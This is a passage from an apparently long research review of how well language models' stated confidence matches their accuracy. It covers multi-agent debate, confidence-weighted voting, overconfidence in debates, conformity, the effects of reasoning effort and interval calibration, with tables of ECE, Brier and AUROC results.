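The six agents in the second-stage discussion are all copies of GPT-3.5, so the three model families contribute only the initial answers.

The number of agents on each side is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the method assigns sides in proportion to the first-stage answers. If all six expert agents give the same answer, all six discussants have to defend it, and their agreement adds nothing to what the first stage showed. Yet in one printed example, an agent keeps its confidence because everyone agrees with it.

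### How well the scores match accuracy

Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues tested the method on 300 questions from each of five sets and on the smaller Business Ethics set. AmbigQA contains questions that can be read in more than one way. The table compares the discussion with six repeated answers from GPT-3.5, scored by combining stated confidence with consistency.

| Questions | ECE, repeated answers | ECE, discussion | Brier, repeated answers | Brier, discussion |
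|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.657 | 0.086 | 0.620 | 0.213 |
| TriviaQA | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| SciQ | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.094 | 0.129 |
| AmbigQA | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| Date Understanding | 0.092 | 0.055 | 0.162 | 0.130 |
| Business Ethics | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.201 | 0.203 |

The discussion had a lower ECE on five of the six sets but a lower Brier score on only two, GSM8K and Date Understanding. On SciQ and AmbigQA, calibration improved while the Brier score got worse. The discussion almost certainly produced less accurate answers there, or confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

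The largest improvement, on GSM8K, is due more to the weak baseline than to the discussion. The repeated answers used for comparison had an ECE of 0.657, so if they were overconfident, as is usual, at most about 34% of them were right. With written working, Xiong and colleagues' GPT-3.5 had solved 80% of these problems, and agreement among five such answers had a lower ECE (0.063) than the discussion. Without GSM8K, the discussion has a better average ECE than repeated answers (0.064 versus 0.079) but a worse average Brier score (0.130 versus 0.121).

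The discussion had a lower ECE than Xiong and colleagues' recommended combination of top-K prompts, repeated sampling and Avg-Conf on all six datasets, and by a wide margin on SciQ (0.035 against 0.221). But a single top-K prompt with four guesses had a slightly lower ECE than the discussion on TriviaQA and Business Ethics.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of discussion. The discussion used three models, practice questions with known answers, programs for arithmetic and web searches for doubtful facts, while the repeated answers came from GPT-3.5 alone. The most direct test compares the scores before and after the second stage, which included the web searches as well as the discussion. Both ECE and the Brier score fell, but the researchers report this test only for TriviaQA, the one dataset on which the full method was worse than repeated answers on both measures.

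Other evidence suggests that the results of debate depend heavily on the tools the models can use. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates among open models, including Llama 70B and GPT-oss-120B. On two sets of questions that require several facts, letting the models retrieve documents cut the share of debates that ended in a wrong answer from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three models to seven made no significant difference.

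### Votes weighted by confidence

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) uses models from different families in the discussion, namely ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Each model first reasons step by step and gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence score. In each round, every model receives the others' answers, explanations and scores, then revises its own. The prompt also includes human explanations that had previously corrected the other models' mistakes, as examples of how to convince them. The discussion lasts up to three rounds and ends early if all three models agree.

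The models choose the group's answer by a vote weighted by confidence. Chen and colleagues spread the confidence numbers out before weighting the votes, because models so often state high ones.

| Stated confidence | Weight in the vote |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 and below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

Suppose two models answer "no" with 0.75 confidence each and one answers "yes" with 0.95. With the stated confidences as weights, "no" would win 1.50 to 0.95, but with the adjusted weights, "yes" wins 0.8 to 0.6. The rule lets one very confident model outvote two less confident ones, which helps only if the more confident model is usually right.

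On 100 StrategyQA questions, ReConcile answered 79.0% correctly, compared with 71.3% for the best debate among three copies of one model. Chen and colleagues also tested the system with one part removed at a time. Accuracy fell by 6.8 points when three copies of ChatGPT replaced the three different models, and by 4.5 points without the convincing examples. Without confidence scores it fell by only 1.3 points, which is about one question in 100 and no more than the variation between runs.

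ReConcile was designed to improve answers, and the models' final level of agreement would make a poor confidence score. According to the paper, the models agreed on every StrategyQA question by the third round, when the group was right 78.7% of the time. The three models' individual accuracies were then about 77%, which suggests that a few disagreements remained. Even so, the share of models in agreement would have been at or near 100% for almost every question, including the fifth or so that the group got wrong, so its AUROC as a confidence score would be close to 0.5.

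### Correcting the scores that debaters exchange

*ReConcile* applies the same table of weights to every model. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, object that this overlooks differences between models, since one model's 90% may be only as reliable as another's 70%. In their system, ConfMAD, GPT-4o-mini debates either Llama 3.1 70B or Microsoft's Phi-4. Both models answer independently, then take turns for two more rounds, reading each other's reasons and confidence scores. Their prompt includes an instruction to pay special attention to the scores. The final answer is the one with the higher confidence.

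The researchers tested both token probabilities and stated confidence. They also tried several ways of correcting the scores before passing them to the other model. The most reliable was Platt scaling, which replaces a score *s* with

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As + B)}}.$$

*A* and *B* come from practice answers already marked right or wrong. For example, if a model's answers with 90% confidence are right about 70% of the time, Platt scaling can lower that confidence to close to 70%.

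Exchanging confidence scores made the answers more accurate. On the general-knowledge exam MMLU, sharing corrected stated confidence raised accuracy from 78.3% to 83.1% for the pair with Llama and from 80.5% to 83.4% for the pair with Phi-4, compared with debates without confidence. Part of this gain may come from using confidence to break ties between the two models, which the debates without confidence broke at random. But the individual models' final answers also improved.

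Correcting the scores did not consistently improve accuracy. Lin and Hooi compared corrected and uncorrected stated confidence scores in eight combinations of partner and question set. Platt scaling raised accuracy in six, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one, for an average gain of 1.2 points. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of practice answers that had similar scores, lowered accuracy in seven of the eight.

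The effect on calibration was much clearer. The next table gives the ECE of stated confidence on MMLU and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The values before debate come from the practice questions.

| Questions and partner | GPT-4o-mini before debate | Partner before debate | After debate, uncorrected | After debate, Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama | 0.138 | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.048 |
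| MMLU, Phi-4 | 0.138 | 0.154 | 0.143 | 0.102 |
| BBH, Llama | 0.193 | 0.253 | 0.217 | 0.117 |
| BBH, Phi-4 | 0.193 | 0.263 | 0.218 | 0.092 |

Without correction, ECE after debate was about the same as for the models on their own. The improvement came from the marked practice answers, not from the discussion. This is some of the most direct evidence against the view that discussion alone corrects models' confidence.

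Platt scaling can still affect which model wins an argument. It normally preserves the order of one model's scores, and therefore that model's AUROC, but because each model gets its own correction, it can change which of two models appears more confident. On the MATH problems, when GPT-4o-mini and Llama initially disagreed and gave different confidence scores, the model with the right answer was more confident in 42% of cases with uncorrected stated numbers and in 72% with Platt scaling. Final accuracy nevertheless fell from 73.0% to 72.5%. Lin and Hooi think tied scores explain such results, since ties give neither model an advantage.

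### Training models to state and use confidence

A model that receives another model's confidence score also has to be able to use it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained models to do this and to state better scores themselves. Groups of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B debated for five rounds and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

They start from a mathematical model by Choi and colleagues (2025), in which debate has no tendency to lead towards the truth. In this model, each debater keeps a count for every possible answer and adds one whenever it hears that answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. Suppose a debater has counted three votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. If the next answer it hears also has a 0.6 chance of being right, its expected belief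 afterwards is

$$0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{6} = 0.6.$$

Any one debate may move the belief up or down, but on average it stays where it was. Now suppose that right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so that a right answer adds two to the count and a wrong one adds one. The expected belief becomes

$$0.6 \times \tfrac{5}{7} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{6} \approx 0.63.$$

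Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer rises on average whenever confidence and correctness go together in this way. The proof assumes the scores are already informative. If wrong answers came with the higher confidence and added two to the count, the same calculation would give 0.57, and the debate would lower belief in the right answer.

The training is meant to make that assumption hold. For an outcome *z* (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and a confidence *w* converted to a value between 0 and 1, the reward is, apart from scaling constants,

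$$r = \lambda_1 z + \lambda_2\,\bigl[z \log w + (1 - z)\log(1 - w)\bigr],$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between being right and being well calibrated. The part in brackets is never positive. At a confidence of 0.9 it is −0.11 for a right answer and −2.30 for a wrong one, while at 0.6 it is −0.51 and −0.92. A model therefore loses heavily if it is sure and wrong. Because the model receives this reward during debates, it can also learn when to follow another model's confidence.

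For comparison, the researchers trained the same models to choose the best answer without any reward for confidence. With equally varied starting answers, the models trained on confidence did better on all eight test scores for Qwen, by an average of 2.0 points, and on seven of eight for Llama, by an average of 1.3 points. (Two of the eight scores are for parts of MMLU.) So models can learn to use confidence in a debate, at least when they are small and all the debaters are copies of one model. These results measure only the accuracy of the answers, not how well the final confidence scores match that accuracy.

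### Two debaters who both expect to win

The most serious challenge to the idea that discussion corrects confidence comes from Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. They held debates on six policy motions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In each debate, one model had to support the motion and the other had to oppose it. Each gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech it privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. There were 60 debates in each of four versions, with these average results:

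| Debaters | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies told the odds were even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Copies shown each other's numbers | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

Every debate has one winner and one loser, so half of all debaters win. Well-calibrated estimates of their chances would average 50% across the two sides, however unequal the debaters were. If a strong model rightly states an 80% chance of winning, its opponent should state 20%. An average of 83.3% is therefore 33 points too high. This conclusion does not depend on who won each debate, which matters because the language models that Prasad and Nguyen used as judges often disagreed with one another.

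In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended by giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this mathematically impossible, which is slightly too strong. The two sides' probabilities of winning must add up to 100% if they are based on the same information, but neither debater had seen the other's latest speech. Two careful forecasters could therefore both be above 50% in an occasional debate, but they could not average 83% over 60 debates.

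The copies that were told the odds were even had the least reason to become more confident, but their average confidence still rose by about seven points, mostly after the opening speeches. The later increase, from 55.8% to 57.1%, was not statistically significant. Some of the rise may have come from models that began below 50%, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which started at 36%. Even so, hearing a capable opponent did not make the debaters less confident on average.

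Reasoning models did no better here. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and QwQ-32B had the highest average opening confidence, both at about 79%. Yoon and colleagues had found QwQ and a larger version of R1-Distill-Qwen better calibrated than non-reasoning models on factual questions.

Confidence rose less when the prompt made the models consider why their opponent might win as well as why they would. Their average confidence went only from 67.0% to 70.1%. It still started well above 50%, so the prompt did more to limit the rise than to remove the overconfidence.

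### Defending a side and looking for an answer

Supporters of discussion can reply that debate is a different task. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters had to defend assigned sides on motions with no verifiable answer, and they estimated their chances of winning rather than the probability that a claim was true. Lawyers may become more convinced of a case as they argue it, but that doesn't show that a group of doctors would become overconfident when discussing a diagnosis. In systems such as ReConcile, the models are looking for an answer and can revise it at any time.

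Assigning sides does itself cause harm. Lin and Hooi tested an earlier debate method in which one model must always oppose the other's answer. It was less accurate than ordinary debate in seven of their eight comparisons, partly because the opposing model gave up answers it could have got right. This supports the reply but also raises a doubt about Collaborative Calibration, whose discussants begin by defending an assigned answer. Unlike Prasad and Nguyen's debaters, however, they are free to abandon it afterwards.

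The reply does not remove the problem, because confidence also rises when models are looking for an answer. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models, one of them Qwen3, discuss questions about cause and effect and try to agree. Neither model stated a confidence below 60%. The models usually became considerably more confident when they changed their answer after criticism, and did not become less confident when they kept it. If criticism can raise confidence but not lower it, average confidence will rise in any discussion. The rise is justified only if accuracy improves to the same degree.

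Discussion also did little to make confidence more informative in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), where copies of one model judge whether a given text supports various statements. The AUROC of their confidence was 0.535 in the first round and only 0.606 in the second. Answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, but those at 0.9 or above only about 58% of the time. Second-round confidence correlated strongly with first-round confidence (0.69) and hardly at all with correctness (0.10).

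### Giving way to wrong answers

Discussion can also reduce accuracy if the models change their answers too readily. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B discuss questions in groups of three, with various mixes of the models. Each model answered alone and then revised its answer over two rounds after reading the others' reasoning. The models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, all ten groups were less accurate after discussion than if they had voted at the start.

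A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others agreed with it, which is when it could have corrected them both. Wynn and colleagues also told the models that they would earn a payoff for each right answer and nothing for agreeing. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases it increased them.

The models in these groups did not state their confidence, so the experiment shows the effect of disagreement, not of confident claims. But Wynn and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna (2025) in which one model calmly gave a true answer and another argued for a false one with confidence and emotion. The model that judged them often chose the false answer and was highly confident in its choice. In *CRAwDAD*, too, models were more likely to change their answer when their opponent stated a higher confidence. It is unclear whether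 they were responding to the number itself or to better arguments that came with it.

A system that passes confidence scores between models therefore depends heavily on those scores being accurate. Lin and Hooi found that when GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 initially disagreed on BBH and gave different uncorrected scores, the model with the right answer was the more confident one in only 41% of cases. Choosing the more confident model's answer in these cases would have given worse results than choosing the less confident model's.

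Conformity also makes agreement a less useful sign that an answer is right. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, studied teams of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral-3-8B on hard arithmetic and science questions. Each copy saw the answers, confidence scores and shortened reasons of up to nine others. Copies adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. Agreement within the teams rose as high as 90.1% while accuracy fell. In the worst setting, the share of questions that at least one copy had answered correctly was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the team finally got right.

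Seeing just two other answers produced a high level of conformity. All three models are small, and larger ones may keep their correct answers more often. Pitre and colleagues included larger models and found a similar pattern. They used language models to label the errors in 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and 500 that ended in a right one. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but models settled on an answer too early in 71% of the failed debates, compared with 20% of the successful ones. This difference may be overstated because the labels for failed debates came from summaries of what had gone wrong, and it is easier to call agreement premature when the answer is known to be wrong.

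## Does longer reasoning make models surer of wrong answers?

In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, both sides became more confident as they argued, although one of them had to lose. A model that reasons at length on its own might also become more confident, because each step that supports its first idea adds another reason to believe that idea. Many reasoning models let users choose low, medium or high effort or limit the number of tokens, so researchers can change the amount of reasoning while keeping the model the same.

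Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* and concluded that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but their detailed results are more mixed.

### High confidence on easy and hard questions

The study covers four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. Four of the five question sets are multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge (school science), parts of MMLU, StrategyQA and GPQA. The fifth, SimpleQA, requires short factual answers. Each model answered with the plain, chain-of-thought, multi-step and top-K prompts. The choice of prompt made little difference, probably because these models reason even without being prompted to. Asking for five guesses lowered ECE for three of the models, but made Claude less accurate and less well calibrated.

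The models usually stated more than 85% confidence. That suited ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where all four got over 90% right, but not SimpleQA, where all four got less than 40% right. Across the five benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude. A model that always stated the same high confidence would have a correlation of −1, but so could one whose confidence rose with its accuracy by a smaller amount, so Gemini's confidence wasn't necessarily constant. Claude was the best calibrated of the four overall.

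### More effort on the same questions

Mei and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning effort only on Claude and o3-mini, because the other models didn't allow enough control over the amount of reasoning. They used o3-mini's low, medium and high settings, estimated how many tokens each setting used, and set matching limits for Claude.

Averaged over both models, more effort led to higher accuracy and better calibration, which the abstract does not mention. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already fairly high, neither measure changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more.

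Confidence probably rose on GPQA too. If the two GPQA figures are percentage points, the sum of accuracy and ECE rose by about five points, which suggests that confidence rose by about five points while accuracy rose by almost 11. On SimpleQA, confidence also rose, but accuracy hardly did. At higher effort, the models failed more often to give their answer in the required format, especially on GPQA, so the results at different effort levels do not cover exactly the same answers.

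Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. ECE rose by seven points for o3-mini and two points for Claude, which means both models became surer of their wrong answers.

Mei and colleagues used questions that models got wrong at both lower and higher effort, so their result can't be due to less confident errors being corrected. Suppose a model makes ten errors at low effort, five with 60% confidence and five with 90%, for an average of 75%. If more effort corrects the first five, the average confidence of the remaining errors is 90%, even though the model is no surer of any wrong answer.

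They suggest that further reasoning reinforces the original mistake, and cite an experiment in which people became more confident with more time to think, even when their answers didn't change. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) fits this explanation, since the result in its title held for four reasoning models as well as for ordinary ones.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) puts the explanation in mathematical form. Its model assumes that the first hypothesis never changes and that each new token tends to support it, so confidence rises while the chance of being right stays the same. That conclusion follows directly from the assumptions, and the paper's experiment gives it little support. When Llama 3.1 8B answered 47 trick questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050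 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning. The paper also reports that average confidence was more than 25 percentage points above accuracy at every level. These two results can't both be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

### Why wrong answers alone are not enough

When confidence in wrong answers rises, whether the scores become less useful for detecting errors depends on how confidence in the right answers changes. In the invented example below, confidence in both wrong answers always rises by seven points.

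| | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 70%, 80% | 65%, 75% | 0.75 |
| High effort, right answers gain 15 points | 85%, 95% | 72%, 82% | 1 |
| High effort, right answers gain nothing | 70%, 80% | 72%, 82% | 0.25 |

Mei and colleagues found that as reasoning effort increased, models gave more answers very high confidence, while answers with 90–95% confidence became less accurate. A stated 90% is therefore less trustworthy at high effort. The scores may still rank right answers above wrong ones as well as before, but the paper does not report AUROC, which would measure this.

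*Beyond Calibration* also measured ranking, but it compared confidence before and after reasoning, not across different amounts of reasoning. Both confidence scores are for the same answers, so accuracy can't affect the comparison.

| Model | Questions | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.567 → 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.751 |
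| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

AUROC rose in five of the six cases, although only Claude's gain in mathematics is clearly larger than the margin of error. It fell for Claude in logic, where reasoning also made calibration worse.

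### Reviewing the reasoning in a new session

Mei and colleagues also tested whether a model could correct its confidence by checking its own work. The model answered a question and stated its confidence. In a new session, it read its reasoning and answer and stated how likely the answer was to be right. Mei and colleagues did not ask it for a new answer, so any change in ECE came from the confidence score. The method resembles Xiong and colleagues' self-probing, except that the model also sees its earlier reasoning.

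The experiment used three review prompts. With the first, the model only had to think about the reasoning. With the second, it had to identify the flaws. The third was the same as the second but hid the original confidence. The experiment tested three models on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA. It excluded Gemini because too little of its reasoning was accessible.

Averaged over the models, the neutral prompt slightly raised ECE, while both prompts to look for flaws lowered it. The improvement was greatest on SimpleQA. In one example, a model dated a 1969 artwork to 1961 with 75% confidence. On review, it wrote that the reasoning relied on guesses from the artists' biographies, and it lowered its confidence to 20%.

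The average combines opposite effects. Reviews improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but made Claude more overconfident, and the share of Claude's scores between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. On a GPQA chemistry question that all the models got wrong, o3-mini started at 95% confidence and gave 95%, 75% and 80% in its three reviews. Claude started at 90% and gave 95% each time, reporting no significant flaws. Claude was the best calibrated before the reviews, so it had less overconfidence to correct, but that does not explain why its confidence rose.

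It is also unclear whether the reviews helped the other two models recognise particular errors. A reviewer told to find flaws may lower its confidence in every answer, which reduces ECE on hard questions without better separating right answers from wrong ones. One sign of this is that the third prompt slightly raised the average ECE on StrategyQA, where most answers were right. As with effort, AUROC would have shown whether the separation improved.

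### Predicting experts' confidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the stronger conclusion that longer reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration. They used 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label their findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and asked models to predict them. A second set covered 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has graded by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

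Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted 41.7% of the climate labels correctly with no reasoning. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a reasoning limit between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Out of 300 statements, the model labeled ten more correctly at the peak than without reasoning, and 18 fewer at 768 tokens. On the cancer set, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason.

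The model also chose labels that were too high, and the excess grew with longer reasoning. Its average rating of the climate statements was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high at 384 tokens. For the cancer set, the excess rose from 15.6% without reasoning to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

The model in this study estimated how sure scientists are of a statement, but never said how likely its own prediction was to be right. A model could wrongly label a statement "high confidence" while being only 40% sure of that label, and it would count as overconfident here even if its own confidence were well calibrated. Longer reasoning led the model to overrate scientific evidence, which is a concern for anyone who asks it about health or climate, but this is weak evidence about its confidence in its own answers.

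Lacombe and colleagues recommend letting models search rather than reason for longer, because search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. But the IPCC reports are public and print the confidence label after each statement, so the model may have found the answers there.

### Questions about images

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) compared three confidence scores for models that answer questions about images. The first was the token probability of the answer. The second was the probability of "yes" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct. This is close to stated confidence, but the model doesn't write out a number. The third was consistency among ten answers.

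One study tested four open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, both with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The questions involved identifying a pet's breed, general knowledge about a picture (OK-VQA), expert knowledge (MMMU-Pro) or mathematics (MathVista). Each cell in the table below gives the expected calibration error (ECE) without reasoning and then with it, averaged over the published results for the four models.

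| Questions | Token probability | Probability of "yes" | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.20 → 0.13 |
| OK-VQA | 0.21 → 0.31 | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.42 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.55 → 0.38 |
| MathVista | 0.21 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.26 | 0.29 → 0.16 |

Reasoning worsened the calibration of token probabilities in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but improved the calibration of consistency in all 16. With reasoning, the probability of "yes" became better calibrated for every model on MMMU-Pro and MathVista and worse calibrated for every model on OK-VQA. This resembles Mei and colleagues' contrast between GPQA and SimpleQA. Reasoning lowered accuracy on OK-VQA for all four models, while on MMMU-Pro and MathVista it usually raised accuracy or left it about the same.

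Welch and colleagues attribute the token probabilities to what they call implicit answer conditioning. The model usually reaches a conclusion in its reasoning before it writes its final answer, so the answer is easy to predict from the preceding text and has a high probability whether or not it is right. In one example, a model concludes that a length is three inches when the right answer is two, and the probability of "3" rises as the reasoning converges on that answer.

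To test the explanation, they masked every mention of the answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning on 3,900 OK-VQA questions, then recalculated the probability of the same answer. They measured ranking on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Masking raised the score from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model reached without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

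Longer reasoning was not what made models surer of wrong answers. Models were less confident when they reasoned for longer, probably because they reason for longer on harder questions. This result comes from comparing different questions, so it doesn't show what happens when a user makes a model reason for longer on the same question.

Consistency avoids the problem because each of the ten answers comes with its own reasoning. If the model is unsure, different chains may lead to different answers, and the disagreement is visible even if every chain ends confidently.

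### Estimates with a range

Models can also express confidence as a range, such as an estimate of 35% with a 95% interval from 30% to 40%. If the intervals are well calibrated, 95% of them contain the true value. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked models for such intervals on 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs, such as what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. It tested nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at up to three levels of effort, and two ordinary models for comparison.

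The 95% intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time. Across all the reasoning models, reasoning effort did not significantly change this share or the accuracy of the estimates. The intervals widened with more effort, so the models expressed more doubt, but far too little to correct their overconfidence.

The choice of model mattered more than the effort level. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparisons between effort levels are less certain because the models did not answer the same questions at each level. DeepSeek's reasoning model ran out of tokens on 88.8% of questions at low effort and gave no usable answer to them, but it answered every question at high effort.

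Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. This method uses questions with known answers to find how far off the model's estimates usually are, measured in widths of the model's own intervals. Each corrected interval then reaches that many widths above and below the new estimate. The corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time in most cases. The distance was typically two to five widths, which the paper describes as making the intervals two to five times as wide. Its formula makes them four to ten times as wide, because the distance applies in both directions. The interval from 30% to 40% would grow to at least 15–55%, which may be too vague to use.

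In a small trial, web search made the estimates worse overall. Unlike the IPCC labels, the statistics did not appear word for word in published sources, so this result supports the suspicion that search helped Lacombe and colleagues' models mainly by finding the labels.

More effort did help in *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), where models could search older news articles before forecasting quantities such as a year's silver shortage. The table shows how often the true value fell within the models' 90% intervals.

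| Effort | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.1% | 65.4% | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Medium | 78.4% | 69.7% | 71.4% | not available |
| High | 76.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 65.0% |

The two Claude models and Gemini became less overconfident with more reasoning effort, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Wider intervals alone can't explain the gains, because a score that penalises width also improved for those three models. Every model remained overconfident at every effort level.

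### Guessing and newer models

Longer reasoning can also lead models to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that models attempted more questions when they reasoned for longer, and so gave more false answers. As reasoning effort increased, wrong answers appeared earlier and recurred more often in the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In one example, the model began by expressing uncertainty, then recalled or invented details that supported its first idea, and ended by answering confidently. If a model declines such questions at low effort but answers them with 80% confidence at high effort, a test run only at low effort will miss the resulting errors.

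*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) varied the reasoning effort of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, but measured how reliably it solved the same kinds of problem on repeated attempts. At maximum effort, the model wrote about 20 times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort and scored 63.0%, only two points higher, a difference well within the margin of error.

Tests of stated confidence on slightly older models still show overconfident errors. In *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave their wrong answers an average confidence above 91%. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Part of the improvement may come from more accurate answers.

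### Changing the model and changing the effort

Mei and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, who found reasoning models better calibrated than ordinary ones, because the two studies make different comparisons. Suppose an ordinary model states 90% confidence on a set of hard questions and gets 40% right. A reasoning model with the same accuracy states 65% confidence at low effort and 70% at high effort. Its ECE rises from 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary model. The reasoning model is better calibrated than the ordinary one at both settings, but its calibration worsens with more effort.

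Training a reasoning model changes its parameters and can teach it new behaviors, such as considering other answers, while the effort setting only changes how much a trained model writes. Even at low effort, the model does some reasoning. The most useful checks may come early in the reasoning, since making Yoon and colleagues' models continue past their usual stopping point did not reliably help.

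The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the type of question. In mathematics or science, further steps can uncover a mistake or confirm a result, which gives the model new evidence about its answer. If the question asks for a fact the model has not learned, more reasoning can't supply it and may only make the model's guess sound more plausible. That would explain why calibration improved on GPQA but not on SimpleQA, although Claude Sonnet 4.6's results in logic show that calibration does not always improve on reasoning problems.

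A better model may help more than a higher effort setting. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier scores differed by at most 0.024 across effort levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, a difference of 0.264.

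## Does the stated number use what the model knows?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense offer two explanations for a bad confidence score, that the model lacks the information it needs or that it expresses the information badly. If the model has the information, a better prompt or further training could produce a more accurate estimate. If it doesn't, it would first have to learn to judge its answers. Researchers can look for the information in open models because they can read the values these models compute internally.

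### Reading accuracy from internal values

A language model represents each token, at each of its layers, as a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Without changing the model, researchers choose weights so that the total predicts something they have measured, such as how often the model answers a question correctly, and then test the probe on new questions. If the probe works, the numbers contain that information in a simple form. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible values for these numbers. Researchers can compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

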